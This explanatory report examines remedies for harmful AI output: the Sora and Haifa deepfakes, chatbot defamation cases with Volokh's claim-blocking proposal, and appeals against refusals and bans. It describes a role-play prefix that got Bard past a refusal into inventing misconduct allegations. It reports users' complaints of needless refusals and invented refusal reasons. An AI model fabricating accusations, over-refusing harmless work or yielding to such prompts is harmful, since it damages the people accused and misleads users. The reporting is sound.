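But the public can have a record of the content even if the original is taken down. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) used a still from Sora that NPR had annotated. The still showed readers what the complaint was about and was hard to mistake for real footage. Even an annotated still would be too much for child abuse material or sexual images of people who have not consented, and a reporter should describe those in words instead.

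A copy is more useful if other people can authenticate it. OpenAI offers a public tool that checks an image for an invisible watermark and for metadata showing that it came from OpenAI's products. The tool can support a reporter's claim about an image's origin, but it doesn't show what the user asked for. A screenshot of a text answer is even weaker evidence, because anyone can forge one.

The developer is better placed to preserve the context of an output. It could remove the output from public view but keep a restricted copy, along with the request, the date and the model version, in case a court or regulator needs it. Private conversations would need stronger protection than public posts, because a general archive of them would expose far more people than it helped.

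Repeating a test can partly make up for a missing copy while the model is still available. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the closing dates as 26 April for the website and app and 24 September for the programming interface that outside software used. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to explain how users could preserve what they had made. That helps the creators, but a historian studying the King videos needs other people's videos, including those OpenAI took down.

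### A fabricated video of Haifa

On 15 June 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings with the words "Live now" and the name of the Israeli city of Haifa. Missiles were falling on Haifa at about that time, but the video did not show the real damage, so unlike the prisoner video, it had no value as a record of the war.

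The post received more than 700,000 views. According to the Oversight Board's full decision, six users reported it a total of nine times, but no one at Meta reviewed it. A classifier sent it to outside fact-checkers, who never reached it. After a user appealed to the Board, Meta defended leaving the video up without a label, saying the video did not directly contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm.

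In March 2026 the Oversight Board overturned that decision. According to *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the Board agreed with Meta that the video did not meet the threshold for removal, but found that Meta should have given it a "High Risk AI" label. Meta reserves this label for realistic AI content that creates a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. The Board reasoned that misleading people is not by itself enough reason to restrict expression, and that a label is much less intrusive than removal.

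The order came too late to help viewers, because the Board's questions had already led Meta to investigate the page and disable three accounts for fake engagement and misrepresentation, which removed the page and the video. SiliconANGLE's *Meta told by Oversight Board better moderation is needed for AI-generated deepfakes* (2026) says the video eventually received the correct label, but the Board's account mentions only its removal. Weeks after the original post, the Board had found other versions on Meta's services, none of them labelled.

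Meta's labelling is slow because much of it depends on users and staff. Its software can add a basic "AI Info" label to still images that carry the right metadata, but for video Meta relies on users to disclose that they used AI, which someone running a fake news page is unlikely to do. Only Meta's policy staff can apply the "High Risk AI" label, and it doesn't reduce a post's reach, although people who try to share the post may see a warning. Some Board members thought Meta should also demote such posts or stop recommending them. Their argument is persuasive for wartime fakes, which can reach most of their audience before anyone reviews them.

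The Board's ruling on a particular post binds Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. The Board made seven, including a separate rulebook for AI-generated content, much more frequent use of the high-risk labels, and watermarks on everything that Meta's own AI tools produce. *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, by Board co-chair Mansour, reports that Meta replied on 8 May. Meta declined to write the separate rulebook and said its existing crisis procedures already covered another recommendation. It described three as partly implemented and was still assessing whether the other two, including more frequent labelling, were feasible. Mansour notes that a few earlier recommendations have been under such assessment for more than two years.

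A label may also need to include more than the fact that AI made the footage. During the same war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. Forensic analysis later found that the video was probably AI-generated, but an attack had really happened. The minister's decision to share the video was newsworthy, which is a reason to leave the post up. A label that mentioned only AI could lead viewers to think the attack was invented too.

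## Complaints by people harmed by an output

A person whom a chatbot falsely calls a murderer usually wants the accusation removed, whereas a label may be enough for a fake video of a bombed city. Platforms handle removal requests through notice and takedown, a procedure in which someone reports a specific item and the host removes it or risks liability for it. This works reasonably well for posts because a post has a fixed text and location. It works less well for a chatbot, which may produce the accusation only once in a hundred answers and in different words each time.

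### How notice and takedown works

The best-known complaint procedure comes from a US copyright law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. To be protected from copyright claims over its users' uploads, a host must publish an address for complaints. A photographer who finds an unauthorized copy of her picture sends a notice to that address, identifying the picture and saying where the copy is. The host checks that the notice is complete, promptly removes the copy and tells the person who posted it. If that person objects, the host restores the picture after 10 to 14 business days unless the photographer sues.

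The DSA extends a similar procedure to all illegal content. A notice should give the item's exact location, such as its web address. If the notice makes the illegality clear and the host leaves the item up, the host can lose its protection from liability.

Someone else can upload the same picture the next day, so some rules also require hosts to keep copies down. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image published without consent and requires them to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2019 case that the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek brought over an insulting Facebook post. It held that a national court may order a host to remove equivalent posts as well as identical ones, as long as software can find them and the host doesn't have to make a new judgment about each one.

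### Complaining about an answer nobody can find

Someone who complains that a chatbot accused them of something usually has no web address to give, because the answer is in another user's account. Deleting the answer would not stop the model from repeating the accusation, and a search for identical copies would miss a reworded version.

A person harmed by a chatbot's false accusation may never see it. If the accusation appears in 1% of answers about them and they ask the chatbot 20 times, there is an 82% chance that none of the answers will contain it. Even if they do see it, a false answer to their own question is not enough for a defamation claim, which requires communication to a third party (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech*, 2023).

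Proving damage is harder still. John Goldberg, reviewing Eugene Volokh's work on AI libel for the legal scholarship site Jotwell, writes that someone has a strong claim if they can show that an employer rejected them because of something false a chatbot made up about them. But he expects a person to struggle to show any loss if they only hear from a friend that a certain question produces a false accusation, and don't know whether any neighbours or colleagues have seen it.

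It can also be unclear who should receive the complaint, since one company may have trained the model, another may run the product and a third may publish the website the model consulted. Even reaching the right company may not help if the people who read the complaint can't change the product. According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, Robby Starbuck alleges that a Google employee emailed him to say she had tried and failed to help and had submitted her resignation.

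### What a company can change

A company that accepts a complaint has several remedies, which differ in how much they fix and what else they affect.

| Remedy | Reach | Cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the page a model retrieves | Every product that uses the page, but only if the page is wrong | Low | Few |
| Block a name | Everything about that name in one product | Low | Removes accurate answers and affects other people with the name |
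| Filter answers for a specific claim | Known claims in one product, including some rewordings | Moderate, since the filter must check answers continually | May block denials of the claim |
| Retrain the model | Every product that moves to the new version | High | May change unrelated answers |
| Remove knowledge from a trained model | Uncertain, and hard to verify | Moderate to high | May damage related knowledge |

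Many chatbots and search tools retrieve web pages before they answer. If a page contains the error, correcting the page is the best remedy, because it also helps people who read the page themselves. But if the page is accurate and the model added the error while summarizing it, there is nothing on the page to correct. Henderson and colleagues describe methods for catching such errors by checking whether a summary adds anything to its source. These checks can stop an invented claim before anyone complains, but they don't work when a model answers without a source.

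A filter can check a model's answers for a particular accusation against a particular person. But a crude filter that blocks any answer that puts Mark Walters's name near the word "embezzlement" would also block an article explaining that ChatGPT made up the accusation against him. Users can also get around a filter or a model's training by rewording a request. In 2023 Google's Bard declined to say what the researcher Peter Henderson had been accused of. When the request began with "Be a great private investigator", Bard invented detailed allegations of academic misconduct, with quotations.

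Retraining has a wider reach but is much less precise. Henderson and colleagues warn that a company worried about defamation could train its model to say only positive things about people, or nothing at all, because that is easier than making it accurate. Such a model would defame fewer people, but it might also omit true information about a sexual predator.

Researchers have also tried to remove particular information from models after training, a process called unlearning, by making the model less likely to produce certain text. The result is difficult to check, because information that no longer appears in response to an obvious question may still appear in response to an unusual one, and later training can restore what seemed to be gone. Like filtering the training data, unlearning does little against fabricated accusations, and a model left with no information about Walters might be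 even more likely to fabricate something about him.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

Blocking a person's name is a quick but crude remedy. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley.

Hood and Turley had both complained publicly about false accusations by ChatGPT. It had described Hood, an Australian mayor, as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. It had also invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley, a US law professor, and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it restored the name.

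Blocking a name affects everyone who shares it. The mayor Brian Hood might have preferred no answer to a false claim that he had been convicted, but a builder or scientist with the same name lost accurate answers without having asked for the block. A teacher with a student named David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class register. Anyone could also put a blocked name on a web page to disrupt ChatGPT's attempts to summarize it.

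A company can narrow the block by adding a person's job or town, but the false claim sometimes arises because two people share a name. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, describes *Battle v. Microsoft* as a case about output that merged documents on two people with similar names. A filter for that complaint has to distinguish between the two people, which the original system failed to do.

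### Volokh's proposal to block specific claims

Law professor Eugene Volokh thinks companies should block false claims instead of names. He proposes a system of notice and blocking in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, the blog he founded. In his example, a chatbot had invented a federal prosecution of a man he calls R.R., along with quotations from publications.

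Under the proposal, R.R. tells the company that the claims are false. An employee searches for the quotations and the prosecution and finds neither. The company then adds the claims to a table of assertions that its product should not make, and a program checks answers against the table and deletes any match. The company doesn't need to alter the model. If the company ignores the notice and the claims continue, a public figure could use the notice to prove actual malice.

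Volokh accepts that the program would miss some rewordings and delete some harmless sentences. He would require only reasonable steps, and a company that took them would not be liable for knowing defamation. A company that considers even these steps impractical would have to prove it. He compares the company to a newspaper reporter whose subject says the story is wrong. The reporter can't just ignore the warning. In 1989 the Supreme Court held against a newspaper whose staff had not listened to tapes that might have cleared the man they were writing about.

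People could get around the filter with clever prompts, but Volokh doesn't consider this a serious problem for reputations. Most damage comes from people who ask an ordinary question about R.R. and believe the answer. Someone who works hard to extract an accusation will probably know it is unreliable.

The proposal works best when no source contains the claim. Volokh would not make a company investigate a real dispute, such as one between a credible newspaper and the person it accuses. Many complaints will be less clear-cut than these two cases. In June 2026 his blog discussed lawsuits over AI summaries that allegedly overstated the accusations in published documents. One plaintiff faced US charges of securities fraud and of breaking registration rules, but before trial a court had ruled against him only on registration. An employee with a search engine could confirm the charges quickly but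 might need a lawyer to tell whether a one-sentence summary was fair.

Notices can also be false. A man with a real conviction could report that the model invented it, and the employee who checks might not find an old record from a local court. Blocking the statement would cost the company less than investigating it or risking a lawsuit, so some companies would block too much. The table should record the evidence for each entry, and the company should be able to reverse an entry if someone shows that the blocked statement is true.

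In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh also worries that strong early cases would encourage weaker ones, each expensive to defend, and that companies might respond by limiting output about real people. OpenAI could bear these burdens more easily than a new competitor. Volokh (2023), in *Large Libel Models*, adds that judges and juries without technical training may have to decide which designs are feasible. These concerns apply more to lawsuits over a model's general design than to notice and blocking, where a jury can consider what the company did after receiving a letter.

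Goldberg thinks victims are more likely to get too little compensation than companies are to pay too much. Many people could not prove their losses, and he expects the technology industry to seek protection from Congress if it starts losing cases.

Henderson and colleagues identify another problem with rules that base liability on what a company knows. A company that examines its model's errors and tries to fix them creates evidence that it knew about them, while a company that never looks may seem innocent. They argue that a good-faith effort to remove false speech should not increase a company's liability. Volokh's system reduces the problem because a company can't avoid learning about a claim when the victim reports it, but courts would still need to protect companies that look for errors on their own.

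### noyb and the right to correct personal data

Under European data protection law, people can complain about false output without proving malice or lost income. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand that a company correct or erase false information about them. The Vienna privacy group noyb has cited these rights in two complaints against OpenAI.

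In April 2024 noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but that would also block other information about them. noyb argued that a company that can't make its system produce accurate information about people should not use it for that purpose.

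noyb's complaint to the Norwegian authority in March 2025 concerned a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man with no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received 21 years in prison. The answer also gave his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, which would have made the story more believable to someone who knew him. ChatGPT later began searching the web for such questions and stopped repeating the story. noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output, adjust the model and pay a fine.

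The complaints have moved slowly. The Austrian regulator passed the birthday complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European headquarters. The Irish regulator received it in September 2024 and was still handling it when noyb filed Holmen's complaint in March 2025. noyb directed Holmen's complaint at OpenAI's US company, arguing that the Irish office did not make the decisions about the product.

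Regulators also disagree about whether a correction has to change the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so people's rights apply to the system's inputs and outputs. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, said that whether a model contains personal data depends on the particular model. If Hamburg is right, a reliable filter could satisfy the GDPR. If a model does contain personal data, a regulator could also require changes to the model.

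Holmen's case shows that a victim can get most of what he needs even if some trace of a false claim remains in the model. He needs people to stop reading that he killed his children, and a web search or a filter can achieve most of that. The trace becomes important if the company later removes the filter, or if another business uses the same model without it.

### Keene v. Google

James Keene's lawsuit in Illinois is a useful test of notice because he says he complained early and the false statements came back. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. The FBI offered him a pardon in exchange for gathering evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Hall was later convicted, and Keene had his record expunged and wrote a memoir that became the television series *Black Bird*.

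Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the court's account of the first complaint. Jimmy Keene alleges that between 24 May and 27 June 2025, Google's AI Overviews told people searching for his net worth that he was serving life without parole "for the murders of three women". An overview for the search "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" allegedly said he was in prison in Butner, North Carolina. Google's system may have confused Keene with Hall, who is serving a life sentence.

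Each overview cited Wikipedia, but according to Keene the linked page did not contain the false statements, so correcting the page could not fix them. Comparing each overview with the page might have caught the errors.

Keene says he complained to Google on 27 May and 31 May, and again after 27 June. He alleges that Google apologized each time and called the statements errors by its AI. He also says that relatives, friends and acquaintances saw some of the overviews, whereas many victims can't identify any third party who read the output.

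On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let Keene's suit proceed over the claims about a life sentence, but not over an overview that said he had been convicted of drug trafficking. Google had argued in a January brief that its disclaimers kept ordinary users from reading the overviews as fact (described in Mealey's *Google*, 2026). Durkin declined to consider the disclaimers at this stage because they were not part of the complaint and Keene said that his lawyer's test searches had not shown any.

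Google also pointed out that readers could click through to Wikipedia and discover the mistake. Durkin replied that many would see no reason to, because a citation makes a factual statement look reliable. He distinguished the case from *Walters*, in which a journalist chose to use a chatbot he knew made things up. In Durkin's view, someone who types a name into a search engine is looking for facts and has not asked an AI system to write anything.

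Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. Bot Mutiny reports that he alleges an overview again said, on 15 June 2026, more than a year after he first complained, that he was serving life without parole in Butner. Other overviews allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. Another, on 28 September, allegedly said he was sentenced to ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene says he never sold guns and never faced a weapons charge.

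The new statement about Butner repeats the 2025 claim almost word for word, so under Volokh's system a table of blocked claims should have caught it. "Kingpin" and "gun dealer" are new accusations, and a company that had blocked only the claim about a life sentence would have needed another notice. The statement about a weapons conspiracy combines Keene's real ten-year term with a charge he denies, so a filter would have to remove the charge and keep the term.

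Keene calls this seventeen months of failure to correct false information and argues that it shows actual malice, which he must prove as a limited public figure. He has not yet had to prove any of these allegations, and Google had not answered the amended complaint in court by 15 October. Google's records will be important evidence. If they show that staff blocked the claim in June 2025 and a later update undid the block, that looks more like carelessness than recklessness. It would be much worse for Google if they show that it apologized without attempting a fix.

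### How rare a repeated claim should be

Suppose 500 people ask a chatbot about someone, and a false claim appears in 1% of the answers. If the answers are independent, with a false-claim rate of *r* and *n* people asking, the chance that at least one person sees the claim is:

*1 − (1 − r)ⁿ*

If 500 people each have a 1% chance of seeing the output, the chance that at least one of them sees it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. On average, five people would see it. If a fix reduced the rate to 0.01%, the chance that anyone would see it would fall to about 5%. The table also shows how many consecutive clean tests the company would need to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than the figure shown.

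| Situation | Rate of false answers | People asking | Chance that someone sees the claim | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 1% | 500 | 99% | 300 |
| Filter that catches 95% of repeats | 0.05% | 500 | 22% | 6,000 |
| Filter that catches 99% of repeats | 0.01% | 500 | 5% | 30,000 |
| The same filter for a better-known person | 0.01% | 50,000 | 99% | 30,000 |

A filter that catches 95% of repeats still leaves more than a one in five chance that somebody reads the accusation. If 50,000 people look a person up, even a hundredfold improvement leaves about five who read it. To reduce the chance that anyone reads it to 5%, the accusation could appear in only about one in a million answers, and confirming that rate would take roughly three million tests in which it never appeared.

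A court therefore couldn't fairly order that nobody ever see the claim again. The company could be sure of complying only by blocking the name, which would harm other people who share it and hide accurate information about the claimant. An order to delete the reported answer would be easy to obey but nearly useless. Volokh's standard of reasonable steps is better, but judges could disagree widely about what it requires.

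A court could make the standard more exact by ordering a test. The court would define the claim by its meaning, as the EU court allowed for equivalent posts, so that "serving life for murder" and "in prison for killing three women" both count as the claim. The company would ask its product a fixed set of ordinary questions, including those that produced the claim before, and show that the share of answers containing the claim stayed below a limit. For Keene, the set should include "Is Jimmy Keene still alive". It should exclude a request to write a crime story about him, because nobody would take the result as fact.

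The acceptable error rate should depend on how much harm the error could do. Getting someone's birthday wrong in one of 100 answers is a nuisance, but a false claim, at the same rate, that they were convicted of murder could make them lose a job. For a serious accusation, 0.01% seems a reasonable starting point, because a company can run 30,000 tests with software and have people check the suspicious-looking answers. A private claimant couldn't do that, so the company should run the tests and share the results.

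The company should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the search system behind it, since an update can undo a fix without anyone noticing. The same test can check for overblocking by asking for true facts about the claimant and about other people with the same name, since a fix that blocks those facts can create problems for several people.

In the United States, a court would normally have to find a claim false before ordering a company to stop making it, because an earlier order would resemble a prior restraint. Getting that finding can take years. Keene's case took almost a year to get past Google's motion to dismiss after it reached federal court. Under Volokh's system, the risk of damages could help sooner by giving a company a reason to act on a convincing notice before a court rules.

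## Reasons and appeals for users who are refused or banned

Users who appeal want a company to give something back, such as a post, an answer or an account, whereas people who complain about a false accusation want the company to stop its model from producing it.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a Czech photographer who appealed in December 2025 after Facebook removed an artistic nude. The Centre, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions, found that the photograph complied with Meta's rules because blurring hid the nipples. It recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026.

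The photographer's appeal corrected a mistake and provided a hearing, in which someone outside the company considered the user's side and made a decision. Appeals can also help the company. If reviewers keep restoring blurred nudes, Meta's classifier or its guidance to moderators probably needs changing.

A hearing has some value even for people who lose. Eder, Russo and colleagues point out in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that a well-reasoned decision can help users judge whether a lawsuit is worth the expense.

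### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

Under the DSA, a host's statement of reasons must identify the restriction on a user's content or account, give the facts and the rule behind it, disclose whether software was used in the decision, and explain how to challenge the decision.

Online platforms, which are hosts that make users' content public, must also offer an internal complaint system. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 20 DSA*, users have at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge. A platform can't leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software.

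Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body. Eder and colleagues count nine such bodies in eight EU countries. The platform pays most of the cost and must engage in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the body's decision.

Reviewers reverse many of the decisions that reach them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives totals for internal complaints and early figures for outside bodies. In *DSA appeals*, Maynard calculated a more recent rate from the largest platforms' own reports. Automattic also publishes figures for its blogging site, Tumblr.

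| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms, after internal complaints | From the DSA's application to February 2026 | 30% of 165 million |
| The largest platforms, after internal complaints | July to December 2025 | 39% of decided complaints |
| Tumblr, after appeals by affected users | July to December 2025 | 47%, leaving out duplicates |
| Outside bodies, on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | January to June 2025 | 52% of closed cases |
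| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, on account suspensions where it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 35% of fewer than 150 |

These percentages are not error rates for moderation as a whole, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and even more likely to take the case to an outside body. The 59% also includes disputes from people who wanted a platform to remove someone else's post. When a platform had removed a post, the Centre disagreed with the decision 52% of the time.

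A user who wins an appeal may still see no change. Appeals Centre Europe made more than 10,200 decisions during the year. In 72% of them the platform had not supplied the content, so the Centre decided for the user by default, without knowing whether the platform was right. Most of these default decisions concerned suspended accounts.

Platforms also differ in how often they follow dispute bodies' decisions. Eder and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where two of them work. TikTok's final handling of content matched the body's conclusions in almost 90% of cases, but Meta's matched in only about 13%. If outside reviewers can't see the evidence, or their decisions don't change what the platform does, the user's appeal is only a formality.

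### What can replace an appeal against a refusal

A ban is a recorded decision about a particular person that lasts until somebody reverses it, whereas a refusal takes seconds and normally leaves the user free to ask again. Companies can therefore argue that refused users don't need a formal appeal because they have quicker options. Those options work quite well for getting an answer, but less well for the other purposes of an appeal.

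| Substitute | Corrects the mistake for this user | Gives the user a hearing | Shows the company what went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | Often, if the wording caused the refusal | Partly, if the user can explain the purpose to the model | Only if the company compares the two requests |
| Retrying the same request | Sometimes, if the refusal was partly random | No | Only if the company compares the attempts |
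| Using another model | Often, if the user has access to a suitable one | No | No |
| Pressing a feedback button | Rarely | No, unless someone replies | Yes, if staff examine the feedback |

Rephrasing is the most useful recourse for a user who is refused. Someone who asks how to "kill" a computer process can say "stop" instead and get an answer immediately, faster than any human reviewer could respond. The user can also explain the request, and the model may then answer. This resembles an appeal hearing, except that the system that made the mistake also decides the outcome. If a separate classifier blocked the request, the model may be unable to reverse the block.

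Retrying a refused request can work only if the model doesn't refuse it every time. If *q* is the chance of a refusal on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is *qⁿ*. With a 60% refusal rate, three attempts have a 78% chance of producing at least one answer.

An honest user who rewords a blocked request six times may also look like someone trying to get round the safety system, which companies forbid. OpenAI's DSA report for 2024 describes software that tracks each account's violations and automatically sends warnings. Users shouldn't have to risk their accounts to correct the company's mistake, so rephrasing a request should not count against them unless there is other evidence of misuse.

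Another model may immediately answer a user who was refused or banned, but it may be worse at the task, cost more, or lack the user's files and earlier conversation. An employee may be allowed to use only one product. The company that wrongly refused or banned the user also learns little from the switch, since it sees at most that the user has left.

A company can learn from a feedback button, particularly if users can mark a response as a mistaken refusal instead of just giving it a thumbs-down. But users have little reason to press it if nobody replies. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes the campaign group's test of a related system, OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content in the EU. The test did not involve refusals, but it is a reason to doubt that a form alone gives users a hearing.

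Human review of appealed refusals could be affordable. If ChatGPT refused 1% of its 2.6 billion daily messages in mid-2025, and users appealed one refusal in 1,000, reviewers would receive about 26,000 appeals a day. Roughly 270 people working eight-hour days could handle them at five minutes each. The refusal and appeal rates are guesses, and an easy appeal button might attract many more cases, but a large company could afford to review at least some appeals.

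Delay is a bigger problem, because a student who needs help tonight gains little from a decision next week. A successful appeal also wouldn't make the model answer unless the company changed the model or gave that user an exception. Individual review makes more sense for someone who will need similar help repeatedly, such as a toxicologist or a security tester. The company could check that person's work once and relax particular restrictions on the account, much as OpenAI already makes exceptions to its usage policies for some partners.

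Companies could give better reasons even without offering appeals. When a classifier blocks an answer, the company's software can record which classifier acted, so a notice can accurately name the category of rule. A model's account of why it refused is less reliable, and a company shouldn't present it as an official finding. The company could still tell the user whether the model declined or another system intervened, because that affects whether rephrasing is likely to work.

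### What users of AI tools experienced

*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a separate study from the survey of 40 social media platforms, examines both the written rules of AI tools and users' experiences with them. The researchers collected policies from 14 US-based text and image generators, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Midjourney and Meta AI, most of them in September 2024 and the rest that December.

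The policies of ten of the 14 tools described action against content, such as blocking a request or removing an image. Only five clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals concerned restricted accounts. Three invited feedback from users who questioned a decision about content. DreamStudio, an image generator, advised people unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt.

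Twelve of the tools nevertheless made users ultimately responsible for what they requested, produced and distributed. A company can reasonably hold someone responsible for publishing a fake photograph, but holding users responsible for an output is harder to justify when they have no way to contest the company's judgment of it.

In the second part of the study, Gao and colleagues searched seven Reddit communities for discussions of moderation in creative tasks, such as writing fiction or making pictures. They found 1,123 relevant posts about six tools and analysed a random sample of 130, along with 3,839 comments.

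The posts included examples of all six tools blocking pornography, scams, hate speech or other malicious requests, and some users of three tools praised this. But users of five tools complained that the tools blocked harmless requests, and users of five described inconsistent decisions. One user reported that Microsoft Copilot's image generator refused "Batman and Catwoman getting married" but accepted a wedding between two other superheroes. Another believed ChatGPT's image generator had rejected the word "headshot" because it can refer to a shooting as well as a portrait.

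Users of all six tools thought the systems ignored the context of creative work, especially in horror, romance and stories with violence. Users of five tools often complained about vague explanations. When one user asked ChatGPT why it had censored a pencil sketch of a fox, it replied that it didn't know. Other users described being given invented reasons.

Users of three tools complained about appeals. One person wrote that it took five months to recover an OpenAI account after a ban over image requests. A Midjourney user who appealed a blocked prompt received a message that the company's "AI moderator" had flagged the prompt as a probable rule violation. Others didn't appeal because contacting support took too much effort.

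The Reddit study is good evidence of how appeals can fail, but not of how often they do, because the researchers searched for words such as "ban", "censor" and "refuse", which people with a grievance are especially likely to use. The posts also date from October 2024 or earlier, and many concern image generators that companies have since changed.

The three best-known chatbot companies now describe account appeals fairly clearly. Anthropic's appeals page has a form for banned users and an email address for people who think they were warned by mistake. Members of an organization whose access Anthropic has paused can request a review. Anthropic also warns that replies are taking longer than usual.

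OpenAI introduced an appeals form between May and July 2026. Before that, it directed users to an email address or its support service. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026) says only that the company "may notify" users of its reasons when it acts against them. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* promises users a notice when Google confirms a violation, and an appeal link if it restricts their account. None of these pages offers a way to appeal a refused request.

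### Why bans suit the platform model

A banned chatbot user has much the same problem as a banned Facebook user. The company has banned an identifiable account and presumably has records of what led to the ban, so a reviewer can examine them and restore access. A banned user can't log in to rephrase a request, and may also lose work, paid services and old conversations, although Anthropic lets banned users delete their accounts and export at least some of their data.

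After repeated violations, Google may go further and restrict the user's whole Google account, which for many people includes email and photographs. A person should carefully review the case first, because an image generator's classifier may have made a mistake.

A fair procedure would name the rule, identify the conversations or conduct at issue and let the user respond before a permanent ban, except where waiting would be dangerous. OpenAI said in its 2024 report that a person reviews appeals against account terminations. In *UK Online Safety Act*, OpenAI sets a target of 10 business days for reviewing reports, appeals and complaints from users in Britain, though complex cases may take longer.

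Human review doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. In *Account Deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a banned user complained of having to disprove an accusation they didn't understand. OpenAI's support staff appear to have replied, confirming the ban and declining to give more information. The company may have had a good reason, since detailed explanations can help criminals avoid detection. But it could usually name the category of rule and the date of the conduct without revealing how it detected the violation.

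Privacy is the main difference between a chatbot ban and a platform ban. An outside reviewer of a Facebook ban can often look at a public post, while the evidence against a chatbot user may be a private conversation about illness or family problems. The reviewer should see that conversation only with the user's consent, and only as much of it as the case requires. Platforms have often failed to give Appeals Centre Europe the content behind suspensions, which suggests that chatbot companies should work out how to transfer this evidence before they offer outside review.

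### Anthropic's 11.4 million bans

Anthropic (2026) publishes enough figures to calculate how often banned users appeal and how often those appeals succeed. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

| Figure | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
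| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Reversals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Banned users were about as likely to appeal as before, but their appeals were three times as likely to succeed. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more carefully or banned a different mix of accounts, but the published totals don't show which. Some appeals may also concern bans from the previous period.

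As in the previous period, the total includes both bans over forbidden content and bans for other reasons, such as using Claude from an unsupported country. Other companies also ban people for reasons unrelated to content. OpenAI lists sharing account credentials and failing to complete an identity check as reasons. A Gemini user who posted *Appeal* on Google's developer forum thought they had lost access because they used an unapproved outside tool.

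The number of mistaken bans is even harder to estimate. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or 0.4% of the total. If the 11 million users who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, there would be about 1.2 million mistaken bans. The true number is probably lower, because people with a strong case have more reason to appeal than spammers with thousands of accounts. But it is probably higher than 42,000, because some wrongly banned users will have given up or never seen the appeal form.

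Anthropic could produce a much better estimate of how many bans are mistaken by having staff re-examine a random sample. If 5% of a sample of 2,000 were mistakes, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. Anthropic could also publish separate results for bans over content, location, fraud and other grounds, which would show whether the rise in reversals had anything to do with speech.

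Comparable figures for OpenAI and Google are scarce. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 126,597 child safety reports and 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but its headline figures don't include bans or appeals. OpenAI's DSA reporting has separate spreadsheets for complaint data, but only for the EU. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company also records warnings in the category for service suspensions, so the total for that category would overstate the number of suspended users.

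Google's policy on generative AI gives no appeal figures. Google's *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025 breaks down government orders by service, with columns for Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube but none for Gemini. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore unusually informative, though it omits the reasons for the bans.

### Which DSA duties reach a chatbot

The DSA defines content moderation as detecting and acting on illegal or rule-breaking content "provided by recipients of the service". A Facebook post fits this definition, but a chatbot's answer comes from the model, not the recipient. A user could argue that the prompt counts because the user provides it, but a refusal normally leaves the prompt on the screen and withholds only the answer.

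The complaint rules are also limited to online platforms, which disseminate users' content to the public. Under the definition reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, this requires making the information available to "a potentially unlimited number of third parties". A private conversation doesn't meet that definition, but a conversation shared through a public link may.

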